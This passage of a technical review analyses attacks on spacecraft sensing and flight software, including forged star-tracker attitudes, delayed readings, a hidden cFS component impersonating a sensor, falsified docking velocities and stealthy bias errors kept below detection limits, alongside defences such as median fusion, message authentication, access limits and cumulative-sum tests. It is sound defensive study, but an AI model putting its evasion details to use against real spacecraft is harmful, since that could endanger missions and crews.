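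With three trackers, tighter limits made the outcome worse. The score was about 74 to 81 when the band between the limits was wide, and 151 to 157 when the upper limit was 0.001 or lower. The higher scores are close to the 161 to 163 recorded with the same upper limits when the malicious tracker was the only one. McAmis and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but one likely reason is that the attack kept the satellite moving. The honest trackers would then have reported real movement above the limit for more than six seconds, and the software would have turned them off while the malicious tracker stayed within the limits. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because the false values also changed at different speeds.

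Checking that the squares of the four numbers add up to 1, as they always should, would have exposed this attack unless the simulated tracker rescaled its values. If all four numbers rise by 0.05 a second from the target attitude, their squares add up to about 1.75 after eight seconds. A more careful attacker could send a valid attitude that turned at an allowed speed.

### Correct readings that arrive late

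The second attack altered only the timing of the readings. The malicious tracker held back its readings for two, three or four seconds and then sent them all at once.

A late reading can make a satellite turn too far. Suppose a controller starts 10 degrees from its target, removes half the reported error every second and keeps using the last reading until another arrives. With a fresh reading every second, the error falls to 5 degrees, then to 2.5. With a longer wait, the controller keeps turning at 5 degrees a second. It stops on target if the next reading takes two seconds and overshoots by 5 degrees if it takes three. If each reading takes four seconds, it overshoots by 10 degrees and keeps swinging 10 degrees to either side of the target.

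The simulated controller was more complicated, but the results with one tracker followed a similar pattern. Bunches of two raised the score by only 10%, to 5.65. Bunches of three raised it to 38.6 when the software left the tracker on, and the satellite was on the border between settling and losing control.

Turning off the only tracker after a bunch of two was worse than tolerating the attack, raising the score from 5.65 to 192. A designer with one tracker and no gyroscope therefore faces the dilemma that McAmis and colleagues describe. Uncompromised trackers may also send an occasional bunch as their electronics age or radiation disturbs them, so a strict shutoff rule could end a mission that nobody had attacked.

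With three trackers, late data from the compromised one did little harm because the other two kept supplying fresh readings. The score rose by 2% at most. McAmis and colleagues report that the manoeuvre took about 3.4% longer, and argue that even this can sometimes be catastrophic because satellites work under strict time constraints, but they give no example. For a 30-second manoeuvre, the delay would be about one second. This might matter for a camera with a very brief view of its target, but most schedules should have room for it.

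Three trackers also made a strict timing rule much safer. The researchers tested uncompromised trackers with increasingly irregular timing, and the software turned off any tracker that sent two readings together. When timing was most irregular, a satellite with one tracker scored 173, while one with three scored a normal 5.13. Random delays rarely affect all three trackers at once, whereas a limit on how fast the whole satellite may turn affects them all. However, these tests lasted no more than two minutes. Over several years, a strict rule could turn off all three uncompromised trackers one after another unless the software restarted them.

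The limit checker is poorly suited to counting repeated bunches. It marks each reading as a pass or a fail, and one pass resets its count of consecutive failures. Some readings in every bunch pass, so the count never builds up. The developer can only set the checker to respond to the first bunch or to ignore them all. A separate application could instead count the bunches in the last minute. It would tolerate one accidental delay but detect a persistent attack.

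Time stamps would also help, since software could correct a reading that is three seconds old for the satellite's movement in that time. But a compromised tracker can put a new time stamp on an old reading, so the flight computer should also record when each reading arrives and check the reading against a gyroscope.

### The average and the middle value

The false-data result with three trackers is surprising because two of them were reporting the correct attitude. The way the software combined the readings probably explains the result, but McAmis and colleagues refer to it only as "sensor fusion", a general term for combining measurements. The appendix plots the satellite's movement but does not describe the method.

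One compromised star tracker can shift the mean of three readings much further than the median. Suppose two uncompromised trackers report 10.0 and 10.1 degrees and the compromised one reports 40. The mean is 20.0 degrees, about 10 degrees from the true value. The median, or middle value, is 10.1, and would still be 10.1 if the compromised tracker reported 400.

The control loop makes the error in the average worse. Suppose the target is 10 degrees and the malicious tracker keeps reporting 40. The controller turns the satellite until the average of all three trackers is 10, which happens when the two honest trackers read about −5. The satellite ends up 15 degrees off target, although the first wrong average was only 10 degrees from the truth. In the simulation, the false values kept changing, so the satellite had no fixed angle to settle at.

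With the median, a single compromised tracker could not have caused errors of that size, because the middle of three readings always lies between the two uncompromised ones or equals one of them. The score should have stayed close to 5.13 as long as the software left both uncompromised trackers on. This prediction comes from arithmetic, and McAmis and colleagues did not test it.

When no tracker is compromised, taking the median is slightly less accurate than averaging. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and each of the three trackers is accurate to 8 arcseconds, the average is accurate to 4.6 arcseconds and the median to 5.4. The difference may be larger in practice, because a star tracker usually measures rotation around its line of sight less accurately than rotation around the other two axes. Spacecraft often point their trackers in different directions so that each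 can compensate for another's least accurate axis, and a weighted average uses this arrangement better than a median does.

The median is also harder to take for a full attitude than for one angle. Three-dimensional attitudes have no natural order from smallest to largest, and taking the median of each quaternion component separately can produce four numbers that do not describe a valid attitude. Software can instead choose the tracker whose reading has the smallest total angular distance to the other two. In the example, that total is 30.0 degrees for the tracker at 10.1 (0.1 plus 29.9), 30.1 for the one at 10.0, and 59.9 for the one at 40, so the software chooses 10.1.

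This rule might still choose a malicious tracker, but only if its reading is nearly correct. Its total can be the smallest only if its reading is no farther from either honest reading than the honest readings are from each other.

### Comparing the trackers in pairs

Software can also compare the trackers' readings in pairs and reject a tracker that disagrees with both of the others. McAmis and colleagues concede that this check would have stopped their false-data attack. In the example, the two uncompromised trackers differ by 0.1 degrees, while the compromised one differs from them by about 30 degrees.

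Their main objection is that a malicious tracker can stay just inside any limit, so adding new limits becomes a "cat-and-mouse" game. They also note that the researchers who proposed pairwise comparison warned that it might not withstand a stealthy attack.

Limiting how far any two trackers may differ restricts the damage in a way that a limit on speed cannot. If the limit is 1 degree, a compromised tracker can shift the average by only a third of a degree. From 500 kilometres up, this moves the satellite's aim on the ground by about 2.9 kilometres. That could ruin a photograph, but it would not make the satellite tumble or turn its solar panels away from the Sun. Keeping the limit but taking the median instead of the average would reduce the error to the difference between the two uncompromised trackers.

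The pairwise limit cannot be arbitrarily tight either, because uncompromised trackers also disagree. Their mounting angles may differ slightly from those recorded in the software, and the spacecraft's structure bends as it warms and cools. If the spacecraft is turning at 3 degrees a second, two trackers that take their pictures one second apart will differ by 3 degrees. The software can correct for most of this difference with time stamps and a gyroscope, or it can use a wider limit during turns, which would let an attacker introduce a larger error undetected.

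McAmis and colleagues raise the more serious problem that pairwise comparison works only if no more than one of the three trackers is compromised. If two compromised trackers report 40 degrees and the third correctly reports 10, the comparison rejects the third tracker, and the median is 40. The satellite then needs evidence from another kind of sensor, and the researchers note that designers often combine star trackers with Sun and Earth sensors.

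Buying trackers from different suppliers reduces the risk that a majority is compromised, but whether it makes the spacecraft safer depends on how the software combines the readings. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of shipping malicious firmware. With one supplier, the chance that all three trackers are malicious is 1%. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one is malicious is nearly 3%, and the chance that two or more are is 0.03%. If the software averages the readings, so that one bad tracker can ruin a manoeuvre, using three suppliers nearly triples the risk. If it takes the median, using three suppliers makes a serious failure about 30 times less likely.

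The researchers also argue that the limit checker does not have room for enough rules. Their checks on three star trackers used 51 of the 176 watchpoints in the default table, before adding any for the power system or temperature. Writing custom rules takes developers' time, and a long table might slow a small satellite's computer, although the experiment did not measure this. But three trackers make only three pairs, so comparing them would need just 12 more watchpoints, for a total of 63, even with a separate entry for each of the four quaternion numbers. The table's size is a reasonable objection to writing a rule for every possible attack, but a weak objection to adding this comparison.

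McAmis and colleagues call for future work on better methods than fixed limits. Jeuken (2026), in *Fault Tolerance in CubeSat Attitude Determination*, tested one approach on a simulated small satellite. A separate Kalman filter handled each group of sensors, and a master filter combined their estimates, so the software could identify a faulty group and exclude it. One fault detector was a neural network that predicted the next values from recent ones, so it could detect patterns over time. Compared with conventional tests, the network improved detection accuracy by 10% and found faults more than three times faster. It needed one of the more powerful computers used on such satellites and could run only at a limited rate.

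Jeuken's simulation included faults such as a frozen star tracker and a magnetometer that reported zero, but no deliberate attacks. A compromised tracker could still send a false attitude that changed in a pattern the network had learned as normal. All the filters also used the same gyroscope to predict the satellite's movement between readings, so a fault or attack there could corrupt every estimate the master filter compared.

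## A hidden component that impersonates a star tracker

McAmis and colleagues gave their attacker control of a star tracker. In *Silent Subversion* (March 2026), researchers at the University of New Mexico produced the same kind of false reading on a simulated satellite through an unrelated component. The component had a minor job and behaved normally throughout testing. In simulated flight, it switched off the star tracker and published made-up attitude readings under the tracker's name, which the ground software displayed as genuine.

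### The experiment

The researchers used a NASA simulator called NOS3. It connects core Flight System (cFS), the flight software from the previous section, to models of a small satellite's hardware and to a ground-station program called COSMOS. They added the component the way developers add legitimate ones. The component started normally and passed unit and integration tests without a warning.

Those tests checked the component's behavior, which was normal until later. The paper therefore shows that functional testing can miss a dormant attack. It reports no search of the code for hidden routines, so it does not show how well a careful inspection would detect one. Many satellite builders could not inspect the code, because suppliers often deliver only a compiled program.

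Once active, the component sent one false reading a second, on the star tracker's schedule and in its exact format, with no observable extra delay. It also started and stopped these readings when operators commanded the tracker on or off, so the tracker appeared to respond.

| | Ground record | Situation on board |
|---|---|---|
| Star tracker status | On | Off |
| Attitude readings | Valid star-tracker data, once a second | Made up by the hidden component |
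| Order to switch the tracker off | None | Sent by the hidden component |

COSMOS records commands from the ground and data the satellite sends down. The order to switch off the tracker passed between applications inside the satellite, so it appeared in neither record. Investigators searching the archive would find ordinary-looking star-tracker data with no sign of where it came from.

The experiment showed only that the false attitudes reached the operators' screen. *Silent Subversion* argues that they would also mislead the satellite's own control system, but it does not measure any loss of attitude control or calculate how large an error would cause one. The simulation by McAmis and colleagues makes such a loss plausible, since false readings from a single star tracker kept the simulated satellite from completing its turn. Neither team used flight hardware. A satellite with gyroscopes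 might have detected the switch from true to false attitudes, because a sudden jump would produce a large residual.

The attacker needed insider access to a supplier or to the hardware before launch, as well as detailed knowledge of the star tracker's messages. Some of that knowledge is public because cFS is open source, but the researchers did not estimate how often an attacker could get the rest. They found no publicly confirmed case of such an attack in orbit. The closest precedent they cite is Stuxnet, malware that showed operators at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant normal readings while it damaged hundreds of centrifuges.

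### A label instead of a sender

The attack worked because the cFS software bus does not check which application published a message. Each message has a label that gives its type, such as a star-tracker attitude, and applications subscribe to the labels they need. The bus checks the message's format and delivers it to the applications subscribed to its label.

Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Without Boundaries*, a follow-up from the same university, that cFS gives each application an identity at startup, but the bus does not attach it to messages. They sent the same device command from its proper controller and from a malicious application, and found nothing in the logs or telemetry that reliably distinguished the two. The malicious application could also file event reports under another application's name, so an onboard log would not necessarily have helped identify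 the sender.

All 18 operational components in the simulator's default satellite were open to at least one of the five abuses the team tested. Vanlyssel and colleagues also compared four other open-source flight frameworks, including F Prime, which NASA used on its Mars helicopter. None had a documented way to authenticate which component had performed an action. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because it relies mostly on documentation, and individual missions may have added their own controls.

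Messages between separate units can have the same problem. In *Stargate*, Ramsey, Gonzalez-Cortes and López-Morales (2026) examined the CubeSat Space Protocol, which many small satellites use for messages on board and to the ground. The protocol does not require the sender's address to be authenticated, and they found 104 operational satellites that use it in some capacity. Their firewall blocked all 11 attacks they tried and added a median of 1.42 milliseconds to a round trip. But it filters traffic from the ground to the satellite, so it would not detect one onboard unit impersonating another.

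### Why more sensors may not help

Taking the median of three star trackers limits the harm one compromised tracker can do, but only if each reading comes from a different device. A component that can publish under two trackers' labels supplies two of the three readings, so it controls the median. Network security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

Buying the trackers from different suppliers does not solve the problem either. In the previous section's example, using different suppliers cut the chance that at least two of three trackers were malicious to 0.03%. But if any of 18 components could impersonate the trackers, and each had an independent 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one was malicious would be nearly 17%.

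The Aerospace Corporation's *Discrepancy Between Redundant Sensor Systems* lists a mismatch between sensors as a possible sign of spoofing. But a component that publishes readings as both sensors can make them agree. Using different kinds of sensors does not remove this weakness if all the readings travel over the same open bus. The simulator's star tracker, magnetometer, sun sensors and GNSS receiver were all among the 18 exposed components, though the New Mexico researchers impersonated only one sensor.

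### Authenticated messages

SPARTA's entry on falsified sensor data, last revised in August 2026, lists six countermeasures, including authentication between onboard components. Each message would carry a cryptographic tag, as Galileo's navigation messages do. A hidden component could still copy the star tracker's label, but without the secret key it could not produce a valid tag.

The tags add little data. If 18 components each send one message a second, 16-byte tags add 288 bytes a second. Managing the keys is harder. If the tags use a shared secret, every application that can check the star tracker's tags can also forge them. Digital signatures take more computation but avoid this problem, because receivers need only a public key.

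NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center is developing authentication for cFS. In *AerLock*, Singh, Pollack and Schoening (2026) describe a software library that seals each message when an application sends it and verifies it on receipt. They argue that simply adding cryptography to flight software fails, because the checks must finish within a fixed time and keep working through reboots and partial failures. AerLock also includes protection against replay, in which an attacker resends an old message with its valid tag. In their slides, they promise limits on processor and memory use but give no measured overhead.

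A tag does not stop false readings from a compromised star tracker that holds its own valid key. AerLock also runs inside the applications, so if an attacker alters a reading on the wire between the instrument and its application, the application seals the false value.

Another weakness in cFS itself, as Vanlyssel and colleagues point out, is that its applications share one memory space without protection from one another. A hidden component might therefore be able to read the star tracker's key, unless the designers keep the key in separate hardware or isolate the applications. SPARTA also recommends encrypting the bus for sensitive messages, but encryption does not hide anything from a compromised component that holds the key.

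### Access limits on the bus

The New Mexico component had no legitimate need to switch off the star tracker or publish attitudes. A bus that enforced a list of permitted senders for each message would have blocked both actions. SPARTA's entry does not list access limits separately, but its authentication advice says a spacecraft must also check whether the sender is allowed to give a command.

Checking a list takes little computation, but the bus needs a reliable sender identity, and applications must not be able to bypass the bus through shared memory. In a 2025 project, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas ran cFS in separate compartments for guidance, data handling and the payload. Processor use fell and message delays changed little, but memory use rose because each compartment needed its own copy of Linux. That could be a problem on a small satellite with little memory.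 A malicious component in the guidance compartment could still impersonate other components there unless the designers set limits for each application.

A list can also omit a message that the satellite sends only in an emergency, and the bus will then block that message when it is most needed. And the list controls only messages sent over the bus. *SpyChain* (2025) describes two malicious components that coordinated through a file instead, and proposes restricting the requests that applications can make to the operating system.

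Access limits look like the best defence against this attack, because the hidden component relied on permissions it did not need. Access limits would not stop a compromised star tracker, which must be allowed to publish attitudes.

### Comparison with a physical model

*Silent Subversion* suggests comparing the reported attitude with a prediction from an orbit model or with other sensors. An orbit model alone is not enough, because it predicts where the satellite is, not which way it points. The reaction wheels provide more useful evidence. A satellite that turns itself with a wheel must change the wheel's speed by

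Δω = Iω / J

where ω is the satellite's turning rate, I is its moment of inertia and J is the wheel's. For a small satellite with I = 0.05 kg m² and J = 0.00001 kg m², turning at 1 degree a second requires a change of about 830 revolutions per minute. If the reported attitude turns that fast while the wheel speed stays the same, the star tracker reading is probably false. If the wheel speed changes but the reported attitude does not, the satellite may be turning in response to a false reading.

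Outside forces can also turn the satellite, but slowly. A disturbance of one millionth of a newton-metre would take nearly 15 minutes to get it turning at 1 degree a second. The same disturbance could get it turning at 0.001 degrees a second in under a second, so the model could not rule out a false drift at that rate. Over an hour, that drift would add up to 3.6 degrees.

A more detailed model might detect smaller errors, but according to SPARTA it needs more computing power and can raise more false alerts if some of its parameters are poorly known. A mismatch does not show whether an attack or a fault caused it. *Silent Subversion* suggests that small satellites could leave the full comparison to the ground, which would delay detection until the next contact. The model also needs wheel speeds that the attacker cannot falsify, so the speeds should reach it by a protected route.

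### Onboard intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system looks for suspicious activity on the spacecraft. Counting messages might reveal a component that published false attitudes alongside the real ones. It would not have revealed the New Mexico attack, in which false readings replaced the real ones, but the command to switch off the tracker could have, because the ground never sent it.

*Towards Embedded Intrusion Detection in Satellites* (Lolive, Auriol and Nicomette, 2025) describes a system under development for NOS3 that could make this comparison. It would record commands as they arrive from the ground and watch the messages on the bus. It would still have to recognise legitimate orders from fault management, which can also switch off a star tracker.

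Lolive and colleagues first tried to detect dangerous combinations of messages with state machines, which track whether events follow an expected order. The results were unsatisfactory because the simulator's behaviour and bus traffic varied unpredictably. Machine learning might cope better, but they had no satellite datasets to train it on, and a satellite has limited memory and computing power.

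The detector itself needs protection from the components it monitors. In the experiments by Vanlyssel and colleagues, a malicious application could stop and restart another application, so it might be able to switch off a detector that ran as an ordinary cFS application.

*SpaceCOP* (Bailey and Tinney, 2026) presents an onboard detector from the Aerospace Corporation and stresses that even a valid command can be malicious. Via Satellite (2025) reports that a project involving Bailey plans to release its tools as open source and then build them into cFS. *Silent Shield* (Roberts) describes a detection payload from Deloitte that has already gone to orbit.

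### False alarms as a weapon

SPARTA warns that attackers may exploit fault management because it can act without commands from the ground and has wide control over the spacecraft. If safe mode has weaker security, a forged reading that triggers it could interrupt the mission and make another attack easier.

Requiring several flags in a row protects against noise but hardly slows an attacker. Suppose a sensor sends one reading a second, and noise causes a flag on one reading in a hundred. If the flags are independent, three in a row will occur by chance about once every 12 days, and six in a row about once every 32,000 years. An attacker who can publish forged readings can trigger six flags in a row in six seconds.

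Authentication can create a similar problem if the software stops using a star tracker after several failed checks. An attacker could then disable the genuine tracker by sending messages with invalid tags in its name. Dropping only the messages that fail verification, as AerLock can do, does no harm to the genuine sensor.

The software should therefore confirm the trigger for safe mode with other evidence before acting on it. If the star tracker reports that the solar panels have turned away from the Sun, the software can check whether the panels are producing less current. It usually has time to do this. A satellite that uses 20 watts and has 40 watt-hours left in its battery can run for two hours without sunlight.

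Some faults leave less time to respond. If a 1-newton thruster stuck open half a metre from the centre of a satellite with a moment of inertia of 50 kg m², after a minute the satellite would be spinning at 34 degrees a second. The software could shut off that thruster's propellant on one sensor's evidence, then wait for corroboration before entering safe mode. An attacker could trigger this shutoff to interrupt a manoeuvre, but the satellite could keep doing its other work.

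The reading used to check a star tracker has to come from a source the attacker cannot reach. On an open bus, one hidden component could forge both the star tracker's attitude and the solar panel current, so the current would be useless as a check. Sending the current reading over a separate wire from the power system to the fault-management computer would make it much harder to forge both.

Safe mode may not remove the hidden component either. Vanlyssel and colleagues found that malicious behaviour could resume after a processor reset because cFS restored data the application had saved. SPARTA recommends a separate cyber-safe mode that shuts down or isolates nonessential functions and runs protected, validated software. This mode would probably have stopped the New Mexico component, whose job was nonessential, but not malicious code already in the trusted software. A false alarm that triggered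 cyber-safe mode would also interrupt the mission, so its trigger needs the same corroboration.

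## A docking approach with falsified velocity readings

A satellite with nothing near it can enter safe mode when its readings look suspicious, but a spacecraft approaching a space station may hit it if the software stops steering. The software therefore has to keep steering while it identifies the unreliable sensor. One option is to replace suspect readings with a motion model's predictions. Wittal and Czernec (2025), of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, simulated this in *FDIR for Autonomous Space Systems for Anomalies and Cyberattacks*. Their simulated cargo craft docked with Gateway, NASA's planned space station in lunar orbit, despite falsified velocity readings. But the false signal was easy to detect, and a smaller, steadier error would probably have gone undetected.

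### Three simulated approaches

The simulated craft is a tug attached to a cargo module, with all 16 thrusters at one end. It starts 10 kilometres from Gateway, slows in stages from 2 or 3 metres a second to 50 centimetres a second, and covers the last 75 seconds at 15 centimetres a second. The speeds and durations in the paper account for only about 2.2 kilometres, so the paper probably omits part of the approach.

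Noisy sensors measure the craft's position, velocity, attitude and turning rate. An unscented Kalman filter combines these measurements into one estimate of the craft's state. To do this, it runs a set of slightly different trial states through the full motion model.

| Run | Velocity readings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Genuine, with noise | Docks at 15 cm/s, using about 100 kg of propellant |
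| Attack without defence | False signal added | Spins, leaves its planned path and wastes propellant |
| Attack with defence | False signal added | Docks, with position and attitude errors close to normal |

Wittal and Czernec describe the false signal in the second run as an attack on the accelerometers, whose readings many spacecraft add up to get velocity. They say it could equally represent an attack on ground radar or a lidar. The simulation therefore tests the effect of false velocities, whatever their source.

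The craft spun even though the attack falsified only its velocity readings. Wittal and Czernec explain that their software handles movement and rotation together, which is normally an advantage but here let the velocity error spread to the rotation. The thruster layout may have contributed, because a sideways push at one end of a craft also turns it.

### Replacing a reading with a prediction

Before each measurement, the filter predicts every sensor's reading from its last estimate, the motion model and the thruster commands. If a reading differs from its prediction by more than 1.3 times the sensor's three-sigma bound (three standard deviations of its noise), the software flags the sensor and gives the filter the predicted value plus simulated noise instead of the reading.

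The velocity noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres a second, so the limit is 1.3 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.39 metres a second. If the filter predicts 0.50 and the sensor reads 0.95, the difference of 0.45 exceeds the limit, so the software discards the reading and uses roughly 0.50 instead. A reading of 0.85 would pass, because it differs from the prediction by only 0.35. The printed algorithm also multiplies the limit by the predicted value, but this looks like a misprint, because the limit would then be zero for a craft at rest.

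The software checks each reading separately, so it starts using a sensor again as soon as a reading agrees with the prediction. The software on ispace's first lander, by contrast, ignored its rangefinder's altitude for the rest of the descent after one large disagreement.

Wittal and Czernec report some false flags on sensors that were working properly, but do not say how many. Chance alone would produce a few, because Gaussian noise exceeds 3.9 standard deviations about once in 10,000 readings and the four sensors supply 12 readings at a time. At one set of readings a second, that makes two or three false flags in 2,000 seconds, and an occasional false flag does little harm. There would be more whenever the prediction was poor, because the limit allows only for the sensor's noise and not for uncertainty in the prediction.

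A long series of substitutions could do more harm, because the filter treats each substituted value as a new measurement. Consider a simplified filter that tracks only velocity, takes one reading a second, and allows for a random disturbance of 0.033 metres a second each time, the paper's figure. With genuine readings, its uncertainty settles at about 0.05 metres a second. After 75 seconds without any readings, the uncertainty should have grown to about 0.29, but if the filter were fed its own predictions, its calculated uncertainty would stay at 0.05. It would then move only 28% of the way towards the first genuine reading, instead of the appropriate 90% or so. The software could avoid this by skipping the flagged readings and letting the uncertainty grow.

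The simulated craft probably coped because only its velocity readings were false. Its position and attitude sensors still worked, and their readings kept correcting the estimate.

### Why this false signal was easy to catch

The false signal grew exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 80 seconds. At that rate, it grows from the size of the ordinary noise to the 0.39 limit in less than two minutes. Ten minutes later, the velocity readings would swing by about 700 metres a second, for a craft that never approaches faster than 3. Any reasonable limit would catch this, so the test provides little evidence about whether 0.39 is a good one.

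The signal also alternated between positive and negative every 8 to 12 seconds. A velocity error that swings between +0.39 and −0.39 metres a second every 12 seconds shifts the calculated position by less than a metre either way, because the positive and negative errors cancel. The attack could therefore do serious damage only once the false signal was large enough for the software to flag.

The results show that the software can switch from readings to predictions without losing control of the craft. But the paper reports only one run of each case, so it gives no success rate.

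### Was it a zero-dynamics attack?

Wittal and Czernec call the false signal a zero-dynamics attack. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012), Teixeira, Shames and colleagues analyse a version that falsifies the commands to actuators, such as thrusters or valves, in a way that leaves every sensor reading unchanged. They write the effect of the false commands as

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Ba(k)

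y(k) = Cx(k)

where a is the false command at step k, x is the resulting change in the system's state, and y is the change in its sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe the system. The attacker needs commands that keep y at zero while x grows. In some systems this is possible with a sequence in which each command is a fixed multiple of the one before.

Suppose that a sensor's reading rises by one unit for each unit of the latest command and falls by two units for each unit of the previous command. In a sequence of false commands of 1, 2, 4 and 8, only the first affects the reading, because 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, 4 − 2 × 2 = 0 and 8 − 2 × 4 = 0. The commands can keep doubling without affecting the reading, and if the first is small enough, its effect disappears in the noise.

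If the multiple is smaller than 1, the attack dies away harmlessly. The multiple depends on the system and on what its sensors measure. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) gives cars as an example. The hidden motion dies away if the sensor measures how fast the car is turning, but in some cars it can grow if the sensor measures sideways acceleration.

"False-data injection" would be a more accurate name for the Kennedy attack, which does not fit this definition. The attack changed the readings and made the residuals grow, which is how the software detected it. A real zero-dynamics attack would leave the residuals unchanged, so the residual test would miss it.

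A zero-dynamics attack on the thrusters also looks impossible in this simulation. The sensors measure position, velocity, attitude and turning rate, so any false command that changed the craft's motion would change at least one reading. A craft with fewer sensors might not be protected this way.

### A steady error below the limit

A less noticeable attack would add a constant 0.3 metres per second to the velocity readings. Teixeira and colleagues call this a bias injection attack. The attacker can introduce the error gradually to avoid a sudden jump, and needs only limited knowledge of the system.

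As long as the prediction is correct, each false reading has an 82% chance of staying below the 0.39 limit. The software would flag about 14 of the 75 readings in the last 75 seconds and accept the others. Fourteen flags would be very strong evidence of a problem, since genuine readings would normally produce none. But the software does not count flags. It replaces the flagged readings and keeps using the sensor.

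An uncorrected velocity error of 0.3 metres a second becomes a position error of 22.5 metres over 75 seconds. The craft covers only about 11 metres in that time, so a sideways error of this size would make it miss the docking port. An error along the approach could be more dangerous. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres a second too low, the controller will speed the craft up until the reading is 0.15 metres a second and the true speed is 0.45. The craft would then reach the station in about 25 seconds, at three times the intended speed and with nine times the kinetic energy.

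As in the GNSS example from the first section, averaging exposes a steady error. The average of 75 independent residuals has a noise of 0.1 / √75, or about 0.012 metres a second, and an average of 0.3 metres a second is roughly 26 times that. If the software keeps a moving average and applies the same limit of 3.9 standard deviations, the average crosses the limit after about 11 false readings. It doesn't cross sooner because the older, genuine readings dilute the false ones.

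### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids much of this delay. It adds up residuals over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes a simple version with one sum for positive errors and another for negative ones. For positive errors, the sum could be

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − 0.05)

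where r is the velocity residual in metres a second. Honest residuals average zero, so subtracting 0.05 each time keeps pulling the sum back towards zero, and the formula never lets it go below. The chapter recommends subtracting half the size of the error that the test should catch quickly, which is 0.1 metres a second in this example. With a steady error of 0.3, the sum grows by about 0.25 per reading. If the alarm limit is 0.81, the test usually raises an alarm at the fourth reading.

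The next table compares this test with the 0.39 limit on single readings. The times are averages calculated for one direction of motion, with one reading a second and a correct prediction. With these settings, each test raises a false alarm about once every three hours.

| Steady velocity error | First flag from the single-reading test | Alarm from the cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 49 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
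| 0.1 m/s | 9 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 0.2 m/s | 35 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 0.3 m/s | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |

The cumulative test helps most with small errors. With an error of 0.3 metres a second, the single-reading test raises its first flag almost as quickly as the cumulative one, and the main weakness is that the software does little with that flag.

Murguia and Ruths (2017) study another version in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. They sum the normalised innovation squared (the statistic from the first section) and subtract a constant b at each step. They set this test and the single-reading test to a chosen false-alarm rate, then calculate how much harm an attacker could do without triggering either.

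The cumulative test is stricter than the single-reading test, which would let a stealthy attack hold every residual just below 0.39 metres a second indefinitely. The cumulative test allows that only briefly because, by their formula, the long-run average of the squared, normalised residual cannot exceed b without an alarm. If b is 2, the largest constant residual that avoids an alarm is about 0.14 metres a second.

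Squaring also helps with signals that swing back and forth, like the one in the Kennedy simulation, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. But squaring discards the sign, which helps reveal a steady error. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes a test that tracks only the signs. Without an attack, residuals should be positive about half the time, but a steady error of 0.05 metres a second would make 69% of them positive. An attacker could keep the signs random and change only the sizes, so the paper recommends combining this test with a cumulative sum.

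None of these tests needs much computing power. A cumulative sum stores only one number between readings, but new flight software may not use one. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025) describes its fault-detection module as "lightweight" and "memoryless", which suggests that it checks each set of readings separately. Choosing a test's settings may be harder than running it, because they depend on how the residuals normally behave. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) chooses them by analysing past residuals, which would also work for a spacecraft with enough flight data.

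### Keeping false data out of the prediction

All the detection times in the table assume that the filter's prediction stays correct, but the prediction soon shifts towards the false readings the filter accepts. The simplified velocity filter moves its prediction 28% of the way towards each reading, so after ten readings the prediction includes all but about 0.01 of the false 0.3 metres a second. The 75 residuals therefore average only 0.014, barely more than the noise in the average. The cumulative sum typically rises to about 0.62 and then falls without reaching its limit of 0.81.

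The tests therefore need a prediction that does not use the suspect readings, such as the backup ephemeris from the first section. In NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020), Carpenter and D'Souza recommend keeping one, mainly so that the filter can restart from it. A common kind that stores averaged orbital elements is, by their estimate, accurate only to tens of kilometres, which is too coarse for docking. For short phases of flight, they suggest saving the filter's estimate and predicting forward from it without new measurements.

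Suppose the software saves its estimate just before the craft slows from 0.5 to 0.15 metres a second. The saved velocity is uncertain by about 0.05 metres a second, and a 5% thrust error during the slowdown adds less than 0.02. A false 0.3 metres a second would still be clearly visible if the craft then coasted predictably. But if the craft experienced the random disturbance that the paper's filter allows for, 0.033 metres a second every second, the average residual would be uncertain by about 0.17 metres a second, and the false 0.3 would be much harder to identify. That allowance is probably larger than necessary for a craft with its thrusters off.

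Carpenter and D'Souza say that during longer operations, the software usually has to refresh the backup from the current filter estimate. A refresh during an attack would copy the false velocity into the backup. The software could reduce this risk by keeping several older estimates and using one from well before the first suspicious residual.

The software can also check the reported velocities without a motion model, by adding them up over time and comparing the result with the measured change in position. Each position reading in the simulation has 10 metres of noise, but the trend over 75 readings gives the speed to within about 0.05 metres a second, so a false 0.3 metres a second would stand out. The check fails if the attacker has also falsified the position, for example through a compromised lidar that supplies both readings.

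The position readings also need protection. With 10 metres of noise, the software would accept position errors of up to 39 metres, even when the craft is only 11 metres from the docking port. Wittal and Czernec suggest that future limits could depend on the distance to the station or on a sensor's record of bad readings. But a tighter limit would reject many genuine readings unless the sensor was more precise, so a real docking would need a more precise position sensor, such as a camera, for the last few metres.

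## Altered images fed to a neural network that guides a rendezvous

A camera can supply the precise relative position that a spacecraft needs at the end of an approach, but software must first calculate the pose from the image. A neural network can do this, but an altered image that looks normal to a person can cause it to give a wrong pose. Wang, Aouf and colleagues tested such an attack in *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation* (2025), a study at City St George's, University of London, funded by the European Space Agency (ESA). They also built a second network that detected nearly all the altered images. However, they trained it on the same kind of alteration that they tested it on. It also examines the same image as the first network, so it cannot verify that the image is genuine.

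### The pose network

In the simulation, a spacecraft with a camera approaches Jason-1, an ocean-monitoring satellite, starting 60 metres away and ending 10 metres away. Wang and colleagues used 3D modelling software to make 32,500 pictures along 13 paths, and trained a convolutional network on 80% of them. A convolutional network passes small filters over a picture to find edges and textures, then combines these into larger features. This one reduces each picture to 1,000 numbers and calculates nine outputs from them, three for position and six for attitude.

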